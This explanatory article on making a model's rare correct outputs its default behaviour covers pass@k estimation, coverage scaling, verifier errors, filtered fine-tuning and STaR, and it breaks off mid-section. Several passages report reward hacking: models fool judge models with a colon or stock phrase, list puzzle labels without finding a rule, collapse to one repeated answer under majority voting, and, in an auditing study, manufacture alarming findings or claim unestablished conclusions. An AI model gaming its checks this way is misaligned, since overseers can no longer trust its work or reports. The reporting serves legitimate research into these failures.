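# Turning a Model's Rare Best Outputs into Its Default Behaviour: Methods, Past Cases and Limits

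## Rare successes, defaults and how each is measured

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. This random picking, called sampling, is why the same model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If a model solves a mathematics problem once in 100 tries, someone who asks it once will almost certainly get a wrong answer. Developers can train the model on that right answer, and on others like it, until it usually answers correctly on the first try. Answering correctly is then part of the model's default behaviour, meaning what it does on a single attempt with an ordinary prompt and nobody selecting among its outputs.

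Most of this training is fine-tuning, in which an already trained model is trained further on a smaller set of examples so that it becomes more likely to produce text like them. The base model is the model before that extra training. The verifier decides which outputs count as successes. It can be an answer key, a test suite, a proof checker, a second model acting as judge, or a person. In filtered fine-tuning, the simplest method, developers sample many outputs, keep those the verifier accepts and train the model to imitate them. Expert iteration repeats this cycle, sampling each time from the newly trained model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) converts the result of an automatic check into a numerical reward and adjusts the model to increase that reward. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs or token probabilities of a teacher, which may be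 the same model with a better prompt or more time to think.

### From one attempt to many

Write p for the success rate, the probability that one sampled answer to a given problem is a success. If the attempts are independent, each fails with probability 1 − p and all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

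For p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is a little under 10% in ten attempts, about 63% in 100 and about 95% in 300. A developer needs an average of 1/p attempts, here 100, to collect one training example, and must also check the attempts.

In practice nobody knows p. Researchers draw n samples, count the c successes and estimate. Putting c/n straight into the formula gives a result that is too low on average, because the curve flattens as p rises. The standard estimator, for which Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give a short proof, works out how often a random k of the n samples would include a success:

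$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose 2 of 200 samples are right and k is 100. A random half of the samples misses both right answers with probability (100/200) × (99/199), about 25%, so the estimate is 75%. The naive formula gives 63%. Walder and Karkhanis also prove that no unbiased estimator exists when there are fewer than k samples.

Pass@1 on a benchmark is the success rate averaged over all its problems, so the same score can come from different patterns of success. Coverage, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in many attempts, can distinguish them. Suppose a model has a pass@1 of 1% on 100 problems. If it solves each problem one time in 100, then 100 attempts per problem will bring coverage to about 63%. If it always solves one problem and never solves the other 99, coverage stays at 1% regardless of the number of attempts.

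Real models fall between those extremes, often closer to the second than one would expect. In Walder and Karkhanis' experiments, Google's small model Gemma 2 9B was tested on MATH, a collection of competition problems, after ordinary reinforcement learning. It solved 22% of the problems with one attempt at each and 43% with 16. If it had had the same 22% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, it would have solved 98% of them within 16 attempts.

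### Three meanings of "rare"

People use "rare success" to mean two different things, and the imaginary benchmark contains both. A success can be rare across attempts at one problem, like a right answer that turns up once in 100 tries. It can also be rare across problems, when a model solves a few items on a long list and fails the rest.

OpenAI's mathematics release of 6 October 2026 is a large example of success that is rare across problems. An unreleased model attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), and the company posted 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, which amounts to solutions or progress on about 9% of the problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases, so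 the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. The paper, written four days after the release, also reports that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

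The 9% is the share of problems the model solved in one pass through the list, and it doesn't establish the model's chance of solving any particular problem. The model might solve the same 372 problems on every pass, or a largely different few hundred the next time. Only a second pass would distinguish these cases. The difference matters for training because a developer can collect successful examples of a problem the model solves 9% of the time after a few dozen tries. If the model never solves a problem, there are no examples to collect, and the developer has to hope for transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that were not in the training set.

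The research group Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice on the 48 research-level problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, once in the ChatGPT web app and once through its own test software. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six problems in each run and eight across the two, so it solved four problems both times and four only once. For the remaining 40, two runs are too few to distinguish a 5% success rate from zero.

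A later record on that benchmark illustrates a model's default performance catching up with scattered earlier successes. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run, all models together had solved 13 of the 48 problems. In a single run, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 and four new ones, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The scores don't show which part of its training was responsible. They are also out of date, since models had solved nearly all of the tier's problems by the autumn of 2026.

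In the remaining sense of "rare", success depends on conditions: a model may fail under an ordinary prompt but succeed regularly with a hint, a tool, a worked example or far more computation. A success rate therefore applies to a problem under a particular set of conditions. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that call for complete proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that people selected some of the proofs as the best of a few attempts, and that the model produced others after people suggested a strategy. Seven months later OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars in computing. By contrast, almost all of the 372 October results came from one agent and one prompt, according to the Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds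 More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

This kind of rarity calls for a different way of collecting examples. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 0.1% of the time when simply asked and 60% of the time when the prompt includes a certain hint. A thousand plain attempts will yield about one success, while ten attempts with the hint will yield about six. The developer does better to collect outputs with the hint and then train the model to produce them without it. This is called context distillation when the special condition is a prompt. In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token.

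### How coverage grows with the number of samples

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, July 2024) made repeated sampling a subject of measurement. It took up to 10,000 independent samples per problem from models of several sizes, on mathematics and programming tasks. The title alludes to the monkeys who type at random until one of them produces Shakespeare. Similarly, with unlimited samples, any model that gives every sequence of tokens some probability will eventually solve every problem, so a coverage figure is meaningful only if the number of samples is stated.

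At feasible budgets the gains were still large:

| Model and task | Few samples | Many samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, MATH | 82.9% at 100 | 98.44% at 10,000 |
| Pythia 160M, MATH | 0.27% at 1 | 57% at 10,000 |
| Gemma 2B, CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% at 1 | 7.1% at 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite (repairs to real software) | 15.9% at 1 | 56% at 250 |
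| All eight Pythia models, CodeContests | 0% at 1 | 0% at 10,000 |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time solved 43%, so a weaker model with 250 tries beat it. This was sometimes cheap, too. Five attempts from the DeepSeek model solved more issues than one attempt from GPT-4o, at less than a third of the price. But the bill for extra attempts comes back with every new question, and that is the practical argument for training the success into the default. Nor does coverage help anyone who cannot recognise the right answer. On MATH, with majority voting or a scoring model in place of an answer key, the share of problems for which Llama 3 8B ended up with the right answer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% between 100 and 10,000 samples. (Some of the correct final answers on MATH may also have come from faulty reasoning, which an answer key does not detect.)

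Brown and colleagues modelled how coverage c grows with the number of samples k using the curve c ≈ exp(ak^b), where a and b are constants for a given model and task. Both are negative when coverage climbs towards 100%. On a graph with a logarithmic horizontal axis, the curve often looks like a nearly straight line, so each tenfold increase in samples adds a similar number of percentage points. The fit was loose in places and worst on a set of formal proofs.

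*Large Language Monkeys* found that models of one family trace curves with the same slope, shifted sideways. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) measured pass@k on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, for models with different training budgets. For a fixed budget, the negative logarithm of the pass rate again followed a power law in k, but the slope grew steeper with more training compute. If that holds beyond short exercises, models trained with more compute gain more from each additional attempt.

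The formula for a single problem predicts much faster progress. With p = 1%, every 69 further attempts halve the chance of having failed so far. Progress on a set of problems is slower because the set mixes easy and hard ones. Sampling solves the easy ones almost at once, and further progress depends on problems with ever smaller success rates. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that coverage on such a mixture is always lower than the average success rate would suggest, and that with enough very hard problems the uncovered share shrinks like n^(−α). To halve that share, a developer must multiply the number of samples by 2^(1/α). With α = 1/2 that factor is four, so each halving requires three times as many new samples as the developer has already drawn. The uncovered share can never fall below the share of problems whose success rate is exactly zero.

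How far one can extrapolate these curves is less settled than the tidy fits suggest. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) forecasts pass@10,000 from dozens to hundreds of samples per problem, and notes that leading developers need forecasts for k several orders of magnitude larger. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) sets a limit on all such forecasts. To compute pass@k over a benchmark one needs the average of (1 − p)^k, which expands into the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^k. A test with n attempts per problem fixes these only up to p^n. Everything beyond that comes from an assumption about how the success rates are spread, and adding more problems to the benchmark does not help. (Researchers also dispute what a success at very large k says about a model's abilities.)

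### Can a model learn from its own output?

Training a model on text it wrote itself looks circular. It could already write the text, so what is there to learn? For unselected outputs the objection is correct, and a line of algebra shows why. Let π(x) be the probability that the model writes text x. Fine-tuning on x moves the model's weights in the direction ∇ log π(x), the direction that makes x more probable. Averaged over texts that the model itself samples, these pushes cancel:

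$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(x)] = 0$$

Now let r(x) be 1 if the verifier accepts the text and 0 if it does not. The average push becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x)\,\nabla \log \pi(x)] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r(x)]$$

and the average of r(x) is the success rate. Both identities are standard, and Walder and Karkhanis build their training method on them. A small step of imitation, on accepted outputs only, therefore moves the model on average towards a higher success rate. Researchers call the result sharpening when the training moves probability towards good outputs that the model could already produce.

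Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on machine learning, makes the same reply in terms of information in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*. A random output of an old model may be worthless as training data, but if a person picked it as the best of 1,024, the choice adds at most 10 bits of information, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. For the problem with p = 1%, learning that a particular answer passed is worth log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. These are small amounts, since two random letters of the alphabet carry a little over 9 bits. Developers learn from one verdict that an answer is good but not why, which is a reason to expect that they need many selected examples to change a habit.

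Gwern's other reply is that a model's own outputs can improve it because no model has computed everything its data imply. People sometimes conclude otherwise from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about the data's source. The rules of chess, for example, determine the best move in every position, but finding that move takes an enormous search. A language model trained on games by Stockfish, a strong chess program, can learn to play decent fast chess without searching. Everything in those games follows from the rules, but the games include the results of Stockfish's search, and training stores part of those results in the model's weights.

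In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. In Gwern's account, training the model on these winners teaches it to do alone what an ensemble of n copies of itself could do. When a reasoning model works through many candidate answers and finds the right one, its successor can learn a better way to think from the transcript. OpenAI's October proofs are an example. A proof adds nothing that the axioms do not already imply, but the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A model that trains on the finished proof does not have to repeat the search.

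Gwern also dismisses the experiments on "model collapse", in which models deteriorate when each generation trains only on random outputs of the one before. The dismissal is reasonable, because developers neither discard all their human-written data nor train only on random outputs, though the essay does not test this. The two replies establish that self-training can work in principle, but they do not measure the gain, and both depend on having a success to select or a search that reached one. The Pythia models produced no successes in 10,000 tries per problem on CodeContests, so filtered fine-tuning would have had nothing to imitate. Their true success rate on any one problem could still be up to about 0.03%.

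## Finding the rare successes and telling them from mistakes

To collect successes, a developer draws many answers to each problem, checks each answer with a verifier, and keeps those that pass. If the verifier gives a score instead of a pass or fail, the developer must also choose a cut-off, such as 8 out of 10 or the best fifth. In a typical set-up, *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) drew 128 answers per problem and had the same model judge each answer once. Training then treats every accepted answer as good, so the model also learns from any wrong answers the verifier accepted.

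### Why rarity makes judging harder

A verifier can accept a failure (a false positive) or reject a success (a false negative). Let f be the share of failures it accepts and t the share of successes it accepts. Of all the samples, a fraction pt are successes that pass and a fraction (1 − p)f are failures that pass. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an accepted output really is a success:

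$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

As successes become rarer, a larger share of the outputs a verifier accepts is wrong, even if its error rates stay the same. For example, a verifier might accept every success and 1% of failures. If the model solves a problem half the time, 99% of the accepted outputs are successes. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, 10,000 samples contain 100 successes, but 99 of the 9,900 failures also pass, so about half of the accepted outputs are wrong. At a success rate of 0.1%, 10,000 samples yield 10 successes and about 100 accepted failures, so about nine in ten accepted outputs are wrong.

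For the training set to be 90% correct, the check can accept only about 0.11% of failures when 1% of outputs are successes, and about 0.011% when 0.1% are. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because it adds successes and accepted failures in the same proportion. A second check can help a lot. If two checks each accept 1% of failures and err independently, only 0.01% of failures pass both, and 99% of the kept outputs are correct when 1% of all outputs are successes. But checks of the same kind tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, cites a finding that nine leading judge models together provide about two votes' worth of independent information.

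Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write short Python functions until one passed the standard tests, then ran a much longer set of tests on it. Code that passed the standard tests was wrong more often when it came from a weaker model, and the share that was wrong grew with the number of attempts. Models solve the easy problems in their first few attempts, so later passes come from the hard problems, where passing code is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in this test, even with free computation.

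The calculation so far holds t and f fixed, but both vary when models act as judges. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as judges of one another's answers, without an answer key. On hard problems, where successes are rare, the judges rejected more of the right answers, which lowers t. Often a judge had worked out its own wrong solution and rejected the right answer because it differed. Strong models' errors were also harder to catch than weak ones', which raises f. The judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. At p = 1%, a judge that accepts 83% of wrong answers raises the share of right answers from 1% to at best 1.2% among the answers it accepts.

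### The verifiers compared

Checking an answer against a key takes almost no computation. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with the key. It most often errs by rejecting a correct answer written in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" where the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four set-ups of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The key can also be wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems, and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

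Unit tests err the other way and pass faulty code, since a test can only catch a fault that it exercises. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django, where the task was to hand a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so it passed 25 patches that would have failed on a numeric one. The paper strengthened the tests for half of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and about 20% of the 11,041 patches that had passed the old tests failed the new ones. A model wrote the new tests, so some of those rejections may be mistaken, though the method includes a step to loosen tests that demand one particular solution. According to *UTBoost* (2025), OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had already employed 93 experienced engineers to vet these tasks, but even experts find it difficult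 to tell whether a set of tests is complete.

Proof checkers come closest to f = 0, which makes them the best verifiers for very rare successes. If no failure can pass, the kept outputs are correct however small p is. But a checker such as Lean verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person or a model still has to translate the original problem into that statement correctly.

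The table adds the other common verifiers. Its figures come from the studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, except those in the last row, which come from Yeadon and colleagues.

| Verifier | Cost | Usual mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Almost free to apply; someone must know the answers | Rejects right answers | Missed 7–14% of right answers in mathematics and 42–65% in general science |
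| Unit tests | Cheap to run, laborious to write well | Accept wrong code | An attacker found a wrong patch that passed on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks |
| Proof checker | Cheap to run; requires formal statements | Accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement | A system that translated answers into Lean and proved them had a precision of 84.5% |
| Trained reward model | Many labelled examples first, then cheap | Varies; some reward style over logic | One accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones |
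| Judge model | At least one model call per output | Accepts wrong answers | Accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones |
| Majority vote | No labels, but many samples per problem | Accepts a common error | The majority was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems |
| Human choice | Highest | Misses or disputes subtle errors | In a pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a physics solution contained an error |

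When successes are rare, the kind of mistake a checker makes matters more than the number of mistakes. The judge model in the table accepted a third of the wrong answers on 500 mathematics problems. On the same problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the right ones. At p = 1%, a checker with the judge model's error rates would accept about 40 failures for every success. The rule-based checker would reject about a tenth of the successes, which the developer can replace by drawing a few more samples.

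### How bad examples get through

A student who simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method, and a grader who checks only final answers will miss the mistake. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this example for one of six kinds of faulty reasoning that they found behind right answers from a small model trained on final answers alone. The most common was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. In what the paper calls a miracle step, the model writes several confused lines and then the correct result, which doesn't follow from them. When the researchers made the model answer these problems without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses 83% of the time, against 63% for problems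 with other kinds of faulty reasoning. They take this as a sign that the model had partly memorised the answers.

As real success gets rarer, a larger share of a model's right answers come from faulty reasoning. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right one time in 1,000. If a model really solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and guesses blindly the rest of the time, about half of its right answers are guesses. Models usually guess better than blindly, which makes that share larger. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that on harder problems, general-purpose models skipped steps and made logical errors more often than models specialised in mathematics.

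More recent models still sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues collected physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found a false statement in 24 of the 154 that reached the right answer. They included false statements that made no difference to the result, so the share of solutions with no valid argument is probably smaller.

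Giving a judge model the answer key does not solve the problem. In the same study, eight judges read the solutions with and without the certified answer. With it, they caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but there was no evidence that they caught more of the flawed solutions that ended in a right one. When seven of the judges were told that a solution's wrong answer was the certified one, they flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than with the true key, because they were largely comparing conclusions. Mang and colleagues had more success when a model graded the whole solution using a marking scheme specific to each problem. After training on those grades, the small model solved 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts, compared with 26.7% after training that rewarded only the final answer.

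Chance can also make a bad decision look good. Suppose an agent books travel, trades or plays a game, and some of its results depend on luck. If the developer keeps only the episodes that ended well, it seems that the model should learn to gamble. The author of ml-notes' *The Applicability Limits of Rejection Sampling Fine-Tuning* set out to prove this and found that, for pass/fail outcomes, it is false. Let q be the probability that an action succeeds. Each action appears among the kept examples in proportion to how often the model chose it, multiplied by q. A model that learns those proportions perfectly has a new success rate of

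$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2]}{\mathbb{E}[q]} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[q]$$

where the averages run over the old model's choices. The inequality holds because a variance, E[q²] − E[q]², cannot be negative. If a model chooses equally between an action that works 90% of the time and one that works 10% of the time, filtering raises its success rate from 50% to 82%. Lucky passes do get in, but good actions pass more often. The result extends to tasks with many steps and a single verdict at the end. It assumes unlimited data, and a developer who has only five successes may well have five lucky ones.

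The guarantee disappears when the developer selects on scores instead of verdicts. In the note's counterexample, one action always earns 0.1, and a second earns +1 or −1 with equal probability. A model that picks each action half the time earns 0.05 on average. If the developer keeps only episodes that score above 0.1, the only ones left are those where the second action earned +1. The trained model then always picks the second action, and its average falls to zero. The developer can avoid this by running each promising action several times and selecting on the average score. The same precaution makes sense when a judge model's scores vary from one reading to the next, because the highest score in a large batch is partly due to luck.

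Some outputs pass because they exploit the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe model judges that approved answers containing only a colon or a stock opening phrase. Such tricks got past Llama 3 70B 81% of the time on average, GPT-4o 15% and OpenAI's o1 6%. Programs can be exploited too. On a set of logic puzzles that asked for a general rule, the checker tested only whether the predicted labels were right, and one model learned to list the labels without finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. Sampling thousands of answers to a hard problem can turn up more tricks than solutions. If the model produces a trick once in 1,000 samples and a real solution once in 10,000, most of the accepted outputs will be tricks. Random verifier mistakes mostly slow training down, in Gupta and Joshi's assessment, but the model can learn a trick that works every time.

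### Recognising a good answer and producing one

If no outside verifier exists, a developer can have the model judge its own answers and keep only those it accepts. This works only if the model recognises good answers better than it produces them. Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as the average quality of the answers after this filtering minus the average quality before. For a single problem with right and wrong answers, the gap is P(success | accepted) − p. It is zero when the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often, even if the model can easily solve the problem.

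A small model may be unable to check its own answers well enough to gain from filtering them, even on a task like sudoku, where people find checking easier than solving. Song and colleagues gave four-by-four sudokus to four models of the Qwen-2 family, and filtering helped only the largest, raising its accuracy from about 9% to 26%. The smaller models could not follow the rules reliably enough to check a grid. The smallest models also gained nothing on school mathematics. With some ways of asking for a verdict, the gain from filtering, measured as a share of the remaining room for improvement, grew steadily with the computation used to train the original model.

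On trivia questions, the gap was under one percentage point at every model size, including for a model that answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues reason that judging adds little because a model either learned the fact or did not. In *The Future of Facts*, however, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could tell whether a proposed answer was right before they could supply it, though in most cases the difference faded with more training. These results can both be true because Davidson and colleagues offered the models prepared wrong answers, while Song and colleagues asked each model to reject its own wrong answers, which it already rates as plausible. Song and colleagues' test is closer to the task of a developer selecting from a model's own output.

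The gap also shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers. The models did better with a single attempt, but their coverage over many attempts fell. Song and colleagues suggest that coverage may have fallen because the models failed to recognise rare correct answers.

### Agreement as a filter

Majority voting is another way to do without an answer key. The developer samples many answers to a problem, treats the most common one as correct and rewards every answer that matches it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with 32 answers per problem. On two of three training sets, the model did about as well as one trained with the answer key. On the third, a harder set of 17,000 problems, its accuracy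 rose as fast as with the key for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to give the same final answer to almost every question, so its answers always matched the most common one and were rewarded.

Voting works at first because wrong answers tend to differ. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. When the majority was wrong, most other wrong answers did not match it, so they correctly earned no reward. This protection disappears as the model's answers become more uniform.

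Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. A developer can stop training when accuracy drops on a small set of problems with known answers, take the votes once from the original model and never update them, or train only on the easiest third of the problems. Their results need some caution because Qwen2.5-Math had probably seen part of the AIME 2024 test during its original training. In other experiments, the same model improved by 21 points on MATH-500 even with random rewards.

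Majority voting is a poor way to find rare successes, even when it is stable. Suppose 100 samples contain the right answer once and a particular wrong answer five times. The vote favours the wrong answer, and training on it makes the right one even rarer. Voting can raise a 60% success rate to nearly 100%, but it tends to reduce a 1% rate to zero. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement over three models in which training on majority votes lost 21.6% of the problems and gained 0.7%, while average accuracy held steady or rose. A little outside checking can improve results considerably. When a system accepted the majority answer only if it could also prove it in Lean, training matched the results obtained with a full answer key.

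### Essays, research ideas and arguments

There is no answer key for whether an essay is good or a research idea is worth pursuing. One substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one, such as whether an argument answers the strongest objection. Breaking quality into parts makes each judgement easier, but judges still tend to be lenient. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, a weak judge had a false-positive rate of 10.3% on medical criteria and 19.8% on scientific ones, measured against a panel of leading models. The rubric itself can also be flawed. In one study, a strong judge applied its rubric consistently throughout training, and the model improved on the listed criteria but got worse overall. Judges who did not see the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78% of prompts.

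Judges also struggle to separate good work from excellent work by scoring it. When Song and colleagues had models rate their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common rating was 10 for every model. Comparing two answers forces the judge to choose between them. A knockout tournament finds a winner among 128 outputs with 127 comparisons. In Song and colleagues' experiments, however, each round generally helped less than the one before, because the surviving outputs are increasingly those the judge misjudges. A tournament also sets no minimum standard, so the winner among 128 poor essays may still be poor.

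*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), an Anthropic study published in October 2026, tested scores against comparisons on this kind of open-ended work. Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded each investigation by itself, either with a score for how concerning its findings were or with a pass/fail verdict on targets that had a planted behaviour. The auditor gamed both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario, and this reward was more robust. Training also had to include harmless targets, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. With half the training devoted to avoiding false alarms, Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit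 quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

The pass/fail reward and the comparison both used targets with planted behaviours, so the test was reasonably fair to each. But the test covered only one task, and comparisons can also be gamed. Gupta and Joshi mention a model that was trained against a reasoning judge and then won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark, partly by producing text that fooled the stronger judge used for the final evaluation.

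The survey's 2026 measurements are better evidence of whether judges apply a criterion correctly than of whether they can spot exceptional work. On the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, 18 judge models had balanced accuracies between 56% and 85%, averaged over criteria that an answer met and criteria that it did not. Suppose a judge could identify the best 1% of essays with 85% accuracy, accepting 85% of the exceptional ones and 15% of the rest. From 1,000 essays it would accept 157, of which eight or nine would be exceptional. That proportion is far too low for the 157 to serve as a training set, but an expert could make the final choice from them instead of reading all 1,000, although the judge would already have rejected one or two of the ten best.

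## Fine-tuning a model on its own selected outputs

Once a developer can trust the verifier, filtered fine-tuning is simple to run:

1. Draw a fixed number of answers from the model for every problem in a training set.
2. Keep the answers that the verifier accepts.
3. Remove duplicates, so that a solution the model wrote twenty times does not count twenty times.
4. Cap the number of answers kept for any one problem.
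5. Fine-tune the model to predict each kept answer, token by token, given the problem.
6. Return to step 1 with the newly trained model. Repeating the cycle makes it expert iteration.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, drew 32 answers to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem, and kept at most ten correct ones per problem. In every round they sampled from the latest model but fine-tuned the original base model, to limit how far it drifted. When they instead kept training the latest model, it did about as well on the kind of programming problem they trained on, but clearly worse on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises held out of training.

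### What the training aims at

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model writes answer y to problem x, and let p be its success rate on that problem. Leaving duplicates and caps aside, the kept answers are random draws from the distribution

$$q(y|x) = \frac{\pi(y|x)\cdot \mathbf{1}[y \text{ succeeds}]}{p}$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Filtering removes the failures, and dividing by p makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again. At p = 1%, each correct answer becomes 100 times as likely. The proportions among the correct answers stay the same: if one success in ten used a particular method, one in ten still does.

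The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average of log(q/π) over answers drawn from q. That ratio is 1/p for every answer that q can produce, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \log(1/p)$$

For p = 1%, the distance is 4.6 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). This equals 6.6 bits, the information that one accepted answer to such a problem provides. No distribution that always succeeds is closer to the original model π than q is, because for any other such distribution r, the distance from π is log(1/p) plus the distance from q. Spread over a 500-token solution, 4.6 nats is less than 0.01 nats per token, which helps to explain how a modest amount of fine-tuning can make a rare success common.

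Training on the kept answers shrinks the distance D between q and the model, and the model's success rate is at least e^(−D). Before training, D is 4.6 nats and the bound gives 1%. Once D has fallen to 0.69 nats, the model succeeds at least half the time. At D = 0, it matches q exactly and always succeeds. This bound is a special case of an inequality that Singh and colleagues use to derive their method from expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure for fitting models with unobserved variables. *BRiTE* (2025) traces many other filtered fine-tuning methods to the same procedure.

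The theoretical 100% applies only to the training problems, and real runs fall short even on those. A developer has a handful of examples per problem instead of all of q. The model can memorise those examples without getting much better at new problems, so developers stop training early. Singh and colleagues stop when results on separate validation problems no longer improve. The same weights also have to work for thousands of problems, and a problem with no successful samples adds no training examples.

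Verifier mistakes further lower the ceiling on accuracy, because a model that perfectly matches the accepted answers also reproduces the wrong ones. If half of the accepted answers are wrong, as can easily happen at p = 1%, that model would be right only half the time.

### Why easy problems crowd out hard ones

If the model samples 100 answers to each problem, a problem it solves 50% of the time supplies about 50 training examples, and a problem it solves 1% of the time supplies about one. Without a cap on examples per problem, each problem's weight in the training is proportional to its success rate, so most of the training goes to problems the model already handles. There is also a 37% chance that the harder problem supplies no examples.

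A cap of ten solutions per problem reduces the imbalance from 50:1 to 10:1. To remove the rest, the developer has to sample the harder problem more, because ten successes take about 20 attempts on the easier problem and about 1,000 on the harder one. A cap of one would give every solved problem the same weight, but it would discard alternative solutions. Singh and colleagues found that the model improved less with one solution per question and one round than with up to ten solutions and three rounds, though that comparison does not separate the effect of the extra solutions from that of the extra rounds.

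Further rounds can also reduce the imbalance. If the first round raises the success rate on the hard problem from 1% to 5%, the next 100 samples will yield about five examples instead of one.

Singh and colleagues sorted mathematics questions by how often the base model solved them. Training helped at every level, but it helped most on questions that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and less on those below 25%. This is consistent with how many training examples each question supplies. With 32 samples, a question solved 1% of the time supplies at least one example only about a quarter of the time, whereas a question solved 50% of the time nearly always reaches the limit of ten.

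### STaR and the trick of supplying the answer

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the cycle to written reasoning. They had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, write one solution to each training question, with a few worked examples in its prompt. They kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on them and repeated the cycle with the fine-tuned model.

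This cycle stalls once the model stops solving new training questions. So for each question that GPT-J failed, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led to that answer. They then removed the hint from the training example, as if the model had produced the reasoning without it.

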